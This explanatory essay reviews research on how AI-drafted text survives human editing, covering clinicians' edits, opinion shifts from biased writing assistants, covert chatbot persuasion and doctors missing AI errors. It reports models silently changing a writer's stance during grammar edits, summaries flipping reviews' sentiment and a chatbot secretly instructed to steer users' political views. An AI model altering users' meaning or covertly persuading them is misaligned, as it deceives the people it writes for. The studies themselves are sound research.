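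AI help doesn't always make texts more alike. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), AI-generated text was detectable in the essays of students who had access to AI, but these essays were hardly more similar to each other than those of other students. The difference was 0.003 on a measure where essays written without AI averaged 0.788. The paper suggests that open-ended essay questions leave room for many answers. Also, unlike Baumler and colleagues' participants, the students didn't all have to start from a complete draft. When the students wrote again a week later without AI, the traces of AI-generated text had disappeared.

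### Doctors' replies to patients

Hospitals keep both the AI draft and the version that a doctor signs, so they can study how drafts are edited in real work. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. GPT-4 drafted a reply to each patient message, and the clinician could start from the draft or from a blank reply. Clinicians started from the draft for 529 of 919 replies (58%).

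The study's best-known figure is that clinicians who used the draft kept a median of 86% of its words. This covers only the 227 of 529 replies with a BLEU-1 score of at least 10%. The researchers chose that cutoff to exclude cases where someone had opened the draft by mistake and then deleted it, but it also excludes anyone who read the draft, disliked it and rewrote it, which raises the median.

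The excluded replies also have puzzling scores, with a median BLEU-1 of 1% but a median ROUGE-1 of 58%. The median length in this group was 37 words. If a 37-word reply contains 58% of the words in a 50-word draft, then about 29 of its 37 words are also in the draft, which is 78% rather than the 1% reported for BLEU-1. Medians don't combine exactly, and BLEU-1 penalises short texts, but neither is likely to explain such a large difference. At least one of the scores is probably unreliable, and the clinicians who supposedly discarded the draft may have kept much of it.

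The percentage of a draft's wording that survives editing is a poor measure of how much its substance changed. In one published example, a patient with norovirus asked about a stool test, and the draft advised waiting until the virus had cleared, which could take up to three weeks. The doctor added some sympathy and further advice, but the most important change for the patient was probably the instruction to wait four weeks.

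Clinicians who choose a draft may also differ from those who don't, or may have received better drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, overall use of the drafts was only 19.4%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that adoption was generally low in hospital pilots and that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they used.

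*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), an early study from Boston, examined the content of replies to patients. Six cancer doctors first answered invented patient messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4 drafts until they would be willing to send them. Each doctor handled 26 messages. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. If we treat the doctors' own replies as the second starting point, 93% of the difference in length survived editing, or (160 − 34) ÷ (169 − 34).

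Two other doctors recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply contained. The drafts gave more education and advice on self-care than the doctors' own replies, but were less likely to tell patients to come in or to say what the doctor would do next. The content of the edited replies differed clearly from that of the doctors' own replies (p < 0.0001), but not detectably from that of the drafts (p = 0.81). The study was small, so it could easily have missed a difference between the edited replies and the drafts. The comparison also used totals for each kind of content, so one doctor's deletion could cancel out another's addition.

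Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors adopted the model's assessment of the patient instead of using the draft to express their own. That would be a form of automation bias or anchoring. The doctors also agreed with each other much more when they had drafts, with an average kappa of 0.52 instead of 0.10. This explanation is plausible, but a busy doctor may leave out self-care advice because typing it takes time, and be glad to send it when the draft includes it. It is harder to explain by the time saved why doctors with drafts gave fewer instructions to come in, since such an instruction takes only a sentence.

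### Notes from appointments

Doctors seem to change even less when the draft is a record of their own conversation. Taylor and colleagues studied 31 doctors in California who had volunteered to try software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. In the 960 of 7,545 notes that had data on editing, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes unchanged.

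Individual doctors changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of words on average. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) also found that, of 207 clinicians, most edited moderately, 28 made very large changes, and four accepted their drafts almost untouched. An average for a whole hospital would not describe the two smaller groups.

Clinicians elsewhere in California edited their drafts heavily. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 62,811 sections of notes. On average, clinicians dropped 3.4 sentences per section and inserted 2.6. The method matched sentences only if their wording was similar enough, so a thoroughly rephrased sentence would count as one dropped and one inserted.

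The same study counted hedges, words such as "likely" and "may" that express uncertainty. In passages that clinicians reworded, the number rose by 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381, and the paper concludes that editing made the notes more tentative. But those passages also became about 43% longer, so the number of hedges per word hardly changed. Individual substitutions are better evidence of caution. In the most common one, clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly", which they did 71 times.

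Clinicians mostly edit for content. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edits to notes from 200 appointments. Tests and procedures came up in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30% and medication in 27%, while only 7.2% concerned tone or expressions of certainty. The sample contained only notes that someone had edited, so it can't show how often clinicians failed to make a change they should have made. As with the wedding vows, much of the model's style stayed in place, but the clinicians had little reason to remove it.

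### Does less access mean less survival?

If people get less text from the model, less of it might end up in their work. Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*. They had 24 students write a short essay on whether colleges should encourage students to study what interests them. Eight wrote without AI, eight could send a chatbot up to three prompts and received short replies with general guidance, and eight could use it without limits.

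The researchers compared each essay with the chatbot's replies to that student. Average similarity was 0.55 with unlimited access and 0.44 with limited access, but with so few students, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the limited group received fewer replies, and those gave general guidance, which is less like an essay. The measure also compared embeddings of meaning, not style, so a student who already agreed with the chatbot would score high without copying anything.

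Most of the students with unlimited access began writing before they consulted the chatbot, so they weren't editing a complete draft from it. They still seemed less sure than the limited-access group that the essay was theirs. Two of the eight said they would submit it as their own work and the other six were unsure, while five of the eight with limited access said they would submit theirs.

### When it doesn't matter, or helps

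Users often want most of a draft to survive editing. The manager asked for a draft to save herself some typing, and her personal style doesn't matter in a sentence about which days the office is open. Some of what survives also came from her, such as facts she put in the prompt. Survival is a problem when what remains is an error, or an opinion or stereotype she wouldn't have chosen.

Keeping the draft can also improve the result. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third told the model what to change. The surgeons who edited directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. Other surgeons in the study, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated the directly edited answers as more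 accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch.

The answers from scratch averaged 90 characters, compared with 335 for those based on a draft, so length may explain some of the advantage. One surgeon gave an unhelpful answer to a question about blood pressure medicine, telling the patient to follow the doctor's instructions. The surgeons disagreed about whether uniform answers were good. One pointed out that a hospital would want all its doctors to give the same date for a check-up. Another said he would answer a question about swimming differently for a villager who swims in a well than for a city dweller who uses a pool.

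When the surgeons strongly disagreed with a draft, they usually deleted it and started again. They were more likely to keep wording they disagreed with only slightly. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week. The surgeon who reviewed it would have said two weeks, but he left the sentence alone because it was "not completely wrong."

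## How a draft's opinions, framing and stereotypes reach the final text and its author

An editor can let an opinion through because it is close enough to her own, just as the surgeon did with the hair-washing advice. The manager's memo argues for three remote days more firmly than she would have, but she has no strong objection. Once she signs it, the director takes the opinion to be hers, and the manager may hold it more strongly after defending it in a meeting. If managers at other insurers put the same question to the same model, all their memos may lean the same way. Researchers have studied each of these steps, mostly in separate experiments, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

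### What models add when they edit

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* tested whether a model preserves the opinion in a text it is asked only to improve. The study used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars, which students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the original essays and the expert's comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku), so they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

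Measured with semantic embeddings, the students' revisions were small and went in different directions. The models' revisions were larger and went in a common direction, even when the instruction was to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for them. In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion but removed the "perhaps". A student checking only for corrected commas could easily have missed these changes.

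In another essay, GPT-5 mini changed the framing but kept the stance. The student supported self-driving cars but first listed four objections, such as the harm to other industries. When asked for a general revision, the model reduced the objections to a remark that the technology was imperfect and added that continued investment was "the responsible course".

These examples are more convincing than the embeddings, which reflect style as well as meaning. In their general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and added many adjectives, so the embeddings could have moved in the same direction partly because the revisions shared a style. The inference that the models favoured self-driving cars is based on examples, and the paper gives no count of how many conclusions the models changed.

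Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured opinion more directly. They told nine models to turn arguments into social media posts or improve existing posts while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. The texts covered 13 disputed topics. Classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with human texts of known stance. The researchers left out results that switched sides, because few users would post them.

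Most combinations of model and topic still showed a lean. When Google's Gemma 3 improved posts, it moved them in favour of every subject except atheism, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. This looks more like a general tendency to sound positive than a partisan preference. Such a tendency might make a memo for remote days warmer and a memo against them milder. But the leans also correlated moderately (0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly, so positivity is probably not the whole explanation. Atheism was an exception here too, because the models gave favourable opinions of it when asked but tended to push other people's posts against it. Asking a model for its opinion is therefore an unreliable way to predict how it will change a text.

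### Summaries that change the tone

A slant can also enter before drafting starts, when a writer has a model summarise her sources. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) studied this with product reviews and news interviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the summary's label differed from the original's in 26.5% of cases across the six models tested, most of them small or old.

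The researchers also asked 70 people whether they would buy products such as headsets and radios. Those who read a model's summary of a review said yes in 84% of cases, and those who read the original said yes in 52%. The difference is 32 percentage points, so those who read a summary were about 62% more likely to say yes, not 32% as the university states.

The researchers deliberately chose summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, which are rare. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), found that summaries by four models turned negative product reviews into positive ones only 1.4% to 2.2% of the time. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers. If 2% of summaries raised purchases by 32 points and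 the others had no effect, the average increase would be 0.6 points. The experiment shows that a summary that reverses a review misleads people who can't see the original, but it doesn't show how much summaries affect purchases in general.

Summaries also tend to draw more on the beginning of a text. In the published version, 10.12% of summaries were clearly closer to an earlier part of the source than to later parts. If the director asked a model to summarise the manager's memo, the summary might leave out the half sentence about training near the end.

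### Do writers keep the lean?

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues at Cornell University. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that completed their sentences with arguments for one side. People with the assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion. Haste did not explain the result, and most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased.

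The researchers had instructed the assistant to take a side, so it probably leaned more strongly than an ordinary model does by default. But the participants saw suggested phrases rather than a complete draft. They could ignore each phrase by typing on, and many of the ideas still reached their paragraphs.

In a study by Bhat and colleagues, writers all answered the same question, and the topics in the AI's suggestions strongly predicted the topics in the finished essays. This remained true after accounting for text that writers had accepted directly, which suggests that they also took up ideas in their own words. Counting accepted words would miss that influence. The correlation probably overstates it, though, because the assistant based its suggestions on what the person had already typed. Someone who had begun a sentence about teenagers would get a suggestion about teenagers, but might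 have written more about them anyway.

A model can also lead people to express no opinion. In a trial reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4o mini. Among those who had it write much of the essay, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among people without access.

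That comparison is weak because people were randomly given access to the model but chose how much to use it. The figure excludes the 28 of the 55 people who used it little or not at all. People without a firm view on money and happiness may have been more likely to let the model write for them, in which case a neutral essay represented them quite well. Comparing all 55 with the other 45 would have avoided this problem.

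### Stereotypes that the writers brought with them

People don't always write what a model suggests. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2024) analysed short stories that 414 people wrote on their phones. The researchers supplied the opening words, such as "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that", and most participants saw up to three suggestions for each next word. Within each story, the suggestions either all followed a stereotype (the doctor is a man) or all went against it (the doctor is a woman).

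The paper reports how many times more often the stereotypical character appeared than the other. The table converts those ratios into percentages of the stories that made the character's gender clear.

| Character who goes against the stereotype | No suggestions | Suggestions follow the stereotype | Suggestions go against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman as detective | 13% | 9% | 42% |
| A woman as president | 6% | 3% | 30% |
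| A woman as doctor | 14% | 12% | 45% |
| A man marrying Joe | 8% | 8% | 25% |
| A woman marrying Sherry | 15% | 11% | 41% |

Suggestions that followed the stereotype made no significant difference, since most people wrote that way already. Suggestions that went against it had a clear effect in every case except Joe's wedding, but never produced a majority of characters who broke the stereotype. The retained share is the difference between the last two columns, about 33% for detectives and 17% for Joe's wedding.

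In these stories, the stereotype came mainly from the writers, who were less likely to accept a word that would make the detective a woman than one that would make the detective a man. Baumler and Daumé calculate what this means for a developer who wants stories to match reality. In 2023, 26.3% of detectives in the United States were women. If the model suggested women at that rate, only about 17.7% of the detectives in the stories would be women. To reach 26.3%, the model would have to suggest women 52.2% of the time. The calculation assumes that the effect grows steadily between the two extremes, which the experiment did not test.

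This could be confirmation bias, with writers accepting the words that fit what they expected. But many had probably pictured a male detective before any suggestion appeared, and they could type "he" as easily as accept "she". An editor who had imagined a man would need to change the name and every pronoun in a complete draft about a female detective, and would have little reason to bother. More of a complete draft's choices might therefore survive, whether they follow a stereotype or go against it. Baumler and Daumé cite earlier work by Dhillon and colleagues in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced opinions more than shorter ones did.

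### When the author's view moves

The Cornell group studied opinions again in two larger experiments, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them in detail.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, always in favour of testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third read a list of the model's arguments, then wrote alone. Afterwards, everyone answered a survey in which the question about testing was hidden among unrelated ones.

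People who had used the assistant were nearly half a point more favourable to testing than people who had written alone, on a five-point scale. Using the assistant also had a larger effect than reading the list. About 30% of the people with the assistant had accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too.

The second experiment recorded the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks in advance. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made the suggestions, which leaned left on some topics and right on others. The opinions of participants who used the assistant again shifted towards its position, while the opinions of those without it did not shift. Because the researchers knew each person's earlier opinion, they could rule out that the groups had differed from the start.

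Most participants called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed completely that it had influenced them. Their denials are weak evidence, as were those of the students who rated the Belgian teacher. But their impression of balance may still have been reasonable, because a person who sees a few suggestions on one topic can't know that the assistant would never suggest arguments for the other side.

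The experiments measured attitudes soon after writing, so they can't show whether the manager would still think differently in a month. They also used deliberately one-sided assistants. An ordinary draft usually contains some arguments for the other side, and a sycophantic model would mostly reinforce the writer's existing view.

### Persuasion, self-persuasion or anchoring?

The simplest explanation for these shifts is that people were convinced by the arguments they read, as may have happened with the essays on arms control. If so, the harm comes from seeing only one side, as it would with a one-sided newspaper article.

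This is only part of the explanation, because the people who read the list of arguments had the same kind of information but their attitudes moved less. However, the timing also differed. A list is easy to skim, whereas the assistant's suggestions appear one after another, when the writer is looking for something to say. The assistant may simply have made people pay more attention to the arguments.

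*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a preprint of a paper by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, suggests that part of the effect comes from people having written the biased views themselves. Psychologists have several explanations for how writing something could change the writer's mind. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when what they have written conflicts with what they believe, so they adjust the belief. According to self-perception theory, people infer their opinions from their behaviour, so the manager might reread her memo and conclude that she strongly favours remote days. A third explanation, biased scanning, is that people writing for one side think of that side's arguments and overlook the others.

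Biased scanning closely resembles the selective accessibility model of anchoring, but neither experiment could isolate anchoring, because the suggestions contained arguments. "Attitude change through co-writing" describes the result more accurately and leaves open which mechanism causes it.

The explanation that writing changes attitudes doesn't easily fit the people who accepted no suggestions, unless they expressed the same ideas in their own words. Bhat and colleagues' results make that plausible. Researchers could check by rating these people's essays. If the essays leaned no more towards the suggested view than those of people without an assistant, but the writers' attitudes still shifted, reading the suggestions must have been enough to shift them.

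Another experiment could separate the explanations further by having people edit a one-sided draft for a colleague who has told them which side to take. They would have an obvious reason for what they wrote, so they wouldn't need to infer their own views from it or feel much dissonance. If their attitudes moved as much as those of people writing in their own name, biased scanning or ordinary persuasion would be the better explanation. The result would matter for speechwriters and assistants, who regularly edit text expressing opinions they don't hold.

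People sometimes follow a machine that gives no arguments. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer in 32.7% of the cases where the AI disagreed and in 0.3% of the cases where it agreed. The AI was biased, and contact with it made the participants' judgements more biased too. They knew only that the AI had been trained for the task, which gave them some reason to trust it. People have less reason to defer to an AI's opinion about the death penalty, because such an opinion doesn't depend on a trained eye.

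### Why the warnings may have failed

In the second Cornell experiment, some participants were told of the assistant's bias before writing, and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in attitudes. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was very surprised, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

Warnings do work in some other experiments with AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried in conversation to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic view that most economists reject. It was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured the political party they opposed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments on a classification task. In two of them, people who knew about the AI's errors followed its biased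 recommendations less often and were less likely to copy its mistakes. In the third, a general warning did not stop people from following the AI's wrong advice, but made them less likely to repeat the bias when they later worked alone.

One difference is how specific the warning is. Someone told that a chatbot favours the other party knows which way to correct for it. According to a passage of the Cornell paper quoted in Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues modelled their messages on warnings in real AI applications, which tend to be general. A classification task also has right answers, so people can notice when the AI gets one wrong, whereas a reasonable-sounding phrase about fracking contains no clear error to notice.

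The two kinds of task also feel different. In a debate, people know the chatbot is arguing against them and can reply, whereas a writing assistant helps with a sentence they have already started. They may agree that the assistant is biased in general and still think a suggested phrase is what they were about to say. The failure of the message given afterwards fits this idea, because people who think an opinion was their own have no reason to take it back. This remains a guess, because no study has compared the two settings with the same warning and topic.

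### Eight weeks of hints

The best evidence against alarm comes from outside the laboratory. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it in everyday life. After four weeks of normal use, some participants, chosen at random, spent eight weeks with a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. At the end, another group had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

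| | Eight weeks of hints | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hints had so little effect partly because they were rare. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention, even though the researchers added news stories and conversation topics to create more openings. The mentions were also short, at a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Among people who received the argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities received the argument more than twice as often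 as those with the fewest opportunities, but were no more persuaded.

Some of the gap may be due to timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but many of the hints were weeks old by the final survey. For people who had a suitable conversation within a day of that survey, the estimated effect of actually receiving the argument was 0.14. That group wasn't random, so the figure is only suggestive, but it would mean a fresh hint has about two-fifths the effect of an open conversation.

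The experiment is consistent with the Cornell results, since the two measured different situations. People in the Cornell experiments wrote about the disputed topic from start to finish, and their views moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, almost exactly the effect of the open conversation in the table. The topics and participants were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it makes sense because in both cases people spent several minutes on one subject with a one-sided partner. People recognised the open conversation as an attempt to persuade them, whereas most of the Cornell writers didn't notice the assistant's bias.

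A request for a draft is closer to the Cornell experiments. The manager raises the subject of remote days herself, and the model replies with a full page on it. The hints had a weak effect mainly because they were rare and brief, and neither is true of her draft. She also has to defend the memo, whereas Velez and colleagues' participants were not asked to defend anything.

Most drafts concern less contested matters than politics. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections and voting made up about 0.51% of conversations with Claude in the United States in late September 2026, and politics and social issues as a whole about 5.75%. People seldom write about politics with a model, which limits the effect of co-writing on political opinion. The effect could be larger for opinions about work, because people write about work all day and often hold those opinions less firmly.

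Another part of the study shows that an effect can last. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media positively to some of them. Those participants' attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

### Many texts moving together

Even a small shift in opinion matters more if it goes in the same direction for everyone. Mor Naaman, one of the Cornell researchers, said in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that many people using the same biased model could change a whole population's position on a policy. A shared model's bias doesn't cancel out across people the way unrelated mistakes tend to.

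Tsirtsis and colleagues worked out how such a lean could spread, using a mathematical model of people who influence each other. Suppose that managers at many insurers read each other's memos on remote days. Each manager's view is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and all of them start at 0.5. An AI rewrites every memo, pulling it slightly towards 0.8:

opinion in the memo = 0.9 × manager's view + 0.1 × 0.8

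The first memos therefore express 0.53. After reading them, each manager forms a new view, giving some weight to what she originally thought and the rest to what she has read:

new view = λ × original view + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the memos

Here λ (lambda) stands for stubbornness. If λ is 0.2, the managers' views move to 0.524 after one round. They then write new memos based on these views, the AI pulls those memos towards 0.8 as well, and the managers' views move to 0.541. Their views settle at about 0.586. The AI changed each memo by only 0.03 at the start, but the managers' views end up shifting by 0.086, almost three times as much.

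But if managers are stubborn, with λ at 0.8, their views settle at 0.507, a smaller shift than the AI's first edit. In this example, the network amplifies the edit only if λ is below about 0.47, so managers must give more weight to each other's memos than to their own first opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found amplification in simulations on real social networks, but its size depends on assumptions about how easily people change their minds. Velez and colleagues found only small effects, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that people do so easily. The calculation also assumes that every memo passes through the same AI. Managers who used models with opposite leans would pull each other back towards the middle.

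A platform's operator can change such a lean for all users at once. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a feature on X that lets users ask Grok to explain a post. Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers traced the difference to a single guideline in X's instructions to the model.

There is some evidence of texts moving together in real institutions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* examined reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading conference on machine learning, for 2026. Detection software had classified 21% of 75,000 reviews as AI-generated, although the conference forbade this. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that had one review by a person and one by a model. The AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether the results could be reproduced, while people were 58% more likely to criticise a lack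 of clarity. The models' scores were also slightly higher, at 4.43 on average compared with 4.13. (The abstract calls this a full point, which the averages don't support.)

Reproducibility is a good criterion, so the AI-generated reviews weren't necessarily worse. Papers would still face different standards depending on whether their reviewers had delegated the work. Reviewers who delegate may also be less critical or less interested to begin with, so the model may not account for all of the difference in scores.

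Convergence can favour one culture over others. Agarwal and colleagues had 118 people from India and the United States write about culturally familiar subjects, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles of writing. According to Baumler and Daumé, they also led Indian writers to portray their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms. A generic festival does no visible harm in one text, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many texts, as with the stories in which the president was usually a man.

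Readers of several texts are therefore at a disadvantage if they don't know how the texts were written. Suppose the insurance company's director asks five managers for their opinions on remote days and receives five memos in favour. If the managers formed their views separately, their agreement is fairly strong evidence. But if all five started from a draft by the same model, the director may be counting the model's default stance five times.

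## Which factual errors reviewers find and which they miss

A lean towards remote days shows up only across many memos, but the manager could discover that the 41% is wrong by checking her own memo against the survey. The figure in the survey is 14%, but nothing about the sentence in the memo gives her a reason to look it up.

### Looking for an error that may not be there

Someone writing a draft herself looks up a figure, such as how many insurers saw fewer resignations, in a source. A reviewer finds the figure already in the draft, and she doesn't know whether the draft contains an error, which sentence it is in or what form it takes.

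Suppose the memo makes 30 statements that the manager could check, one of them is wrong, and each check takes four minutes. If she checks them in random order, she will find the error after 15.5 checks on average, or about an hour. She doesn't know it is the only error, so she has to check the rest, which brings the total to two hours. If the memo has no errors, the full check still takes two hours, and she sends the same text as a colleague who only skimmed it.

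Few people check everything, so the catch rate depends on what they choose to look at and on what happens next:

catch rate = share of errors examined × share of those recognised × share of those properly corrected

If the manager examines a third of the statements, recognises 90% of the errors in them and corrects every error she recognises, her catch rate is 30%. Most studies measure only this catch rate, which is the product of the other three rates.

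Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that compared AI-generated replies with real ones, using 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend more time editing a draft than they would need to write the reply. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the drafts were often too long, skipped follow-up questions and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

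### Additions, substitutions and omissions

An unsupported addition is a statement with no basis in the sources. The memo would contain one if it said that the claims department had surveyed its staff about remote days. To detect it, a reviewer has to search the sources and find no support for it. But the manager might not need the sources, because she would know that nobody had done such a survey.

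A plausible substitution replaces a correct detail with a wrong one of the same kind, such as 41% for 14%. The source is real and covers the subject, so the reviewer has to check the exact detail against it. Medical abbreviations create many opportunities for this error. "BS" can stand for bowel sounds, breath sounds or blood sugar, and "BS normal" makes sense with any of them.

An omission is something the reader needs that the draft leaves out, such as a proper account of how hard it is to train new staff remotely. To find one, the reviewer has to decide what the memo should contain, from the sources or her own knowledge, and then look for each item in the draft. Reading the draft carefully isn't enough, because there is no sentence for her to check. The skipped follow-up questions in the Dartmouth study are omissions, and a reply without a question about how long a fever has lasted can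 still seem complete.

Some errors are both substitutions and omissions. For example, a draft might give a stomach virus as the cause of symptoms that come from a more serious illness, and also leave out the advice to go to hospital.

### Four flawed drafts among eighteen

Biro and colleagues tested doctors on such errors in a 2025 simulation, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor edited and "sent" AI-generated replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the replies contained an error.

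Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes that can begin with vomiting and stomach pain.

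On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts. According to a summary by epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each error. Fifteen missed the ketoacidosis. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts, and that may have been luck. If every doctor had an independent one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would be a 22% chance that at least one of the 20 would catch all four.

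Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft without edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft edited the message but left the problem in place. They may have adjusted the tone or added a detail, or they may have noticed the problem and dealt with it inadequately.

Afterwards, 95% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Doctors can only rate what they have noticed, which helps explain why the ratings were so high despite the low catch rate. The average doctor caught one or two flawed drafts, so the other 16 or 17 of the 18 would have seemed good. When a reviewer misses an error, she counts that draft as a good one in deciding how far to trust the next, so her trust is poor evidence that she is catching the errors.

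Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts made the doctors less vigilant. The study can't test this explanation, because every doctor saw the same proportion of flawed drafts. If it is right, doctors may catch an even smaller share of errors in ordinary practice when fewer than four in 18 drafts are flawed. But they might also take more care with real patients, whose histories they often know.

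### Inventions and abbreviations in a children's emergency department

Biro and colleagues chose which errors the doctors would see, whereas *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that examined the errors a model made in real work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to have a discharge document either assembled by staff from standard templates or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with a model's draft.

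Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%).

With so few errors, both percentages are imprecise. A standard calculation gives a range of about 61% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the abbreviations. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the calculation treats every error as independent, and the same doctor may have missed the same abbreviation several times. The trial also randomised which children got a drafted document, but not the kinds of error, so the additions may have differed from the abbreviations in length, position or importance.

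An invention may be easier to catch because it describes something the doctor would remember, such as a test or a piece of advice. If she treated the child an hour ago, she can check the draft against her memory without opening the record. A wrongly expanded abbreviation usually appears in an otherwise correct sentence, so she may take in the general meaning and move on.

She may also have noticed the wrong expansion and thought it too trivial to correct. The raters found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records, which is consistent with this. That would make the 27% less worrying, but it would not show that doctors reliably catch wrong expansions that matter.

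Biro and colleagues' simulation had similar results. Of its four planted errors, the misspelled medicine and the outdated vaccine advice were substitutions, the missing warning about a blood clot was an omission, and the error in the ketoacidosis draft was both. None was purely an invention. Doctors caught each error between 25% and 35% of the time, close to the 27% for abbreviations. The agreement is only rough, because the doctors, tasks and errors were different and a single example can't represent a whole category. Still, doctors in both studies mostly missed errors when the text still made sense and looked complete.

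Yesil warns against treating the number of edits as proof of safety. Here, doctors edited 83% of the drafts, but 20 of the 44 errors remained. If each of those 20 was in a different document, about a third of the 58 documents went into the records signed by a doctor and still containing an error.

### One catch rate for a mixture of errors

The doctors caught 24 of the 44 errors, or 55%, but this combined rate describes neither kind of error well. It also depends on the model happening to make 22 errors of each kind. The table keeps the doctors' catch rates as they were in the trial, at 82% for additions and 27% for wrong expansions, and changes only the errors the model makes. The first row shows the trial, and the others are hypothetical.

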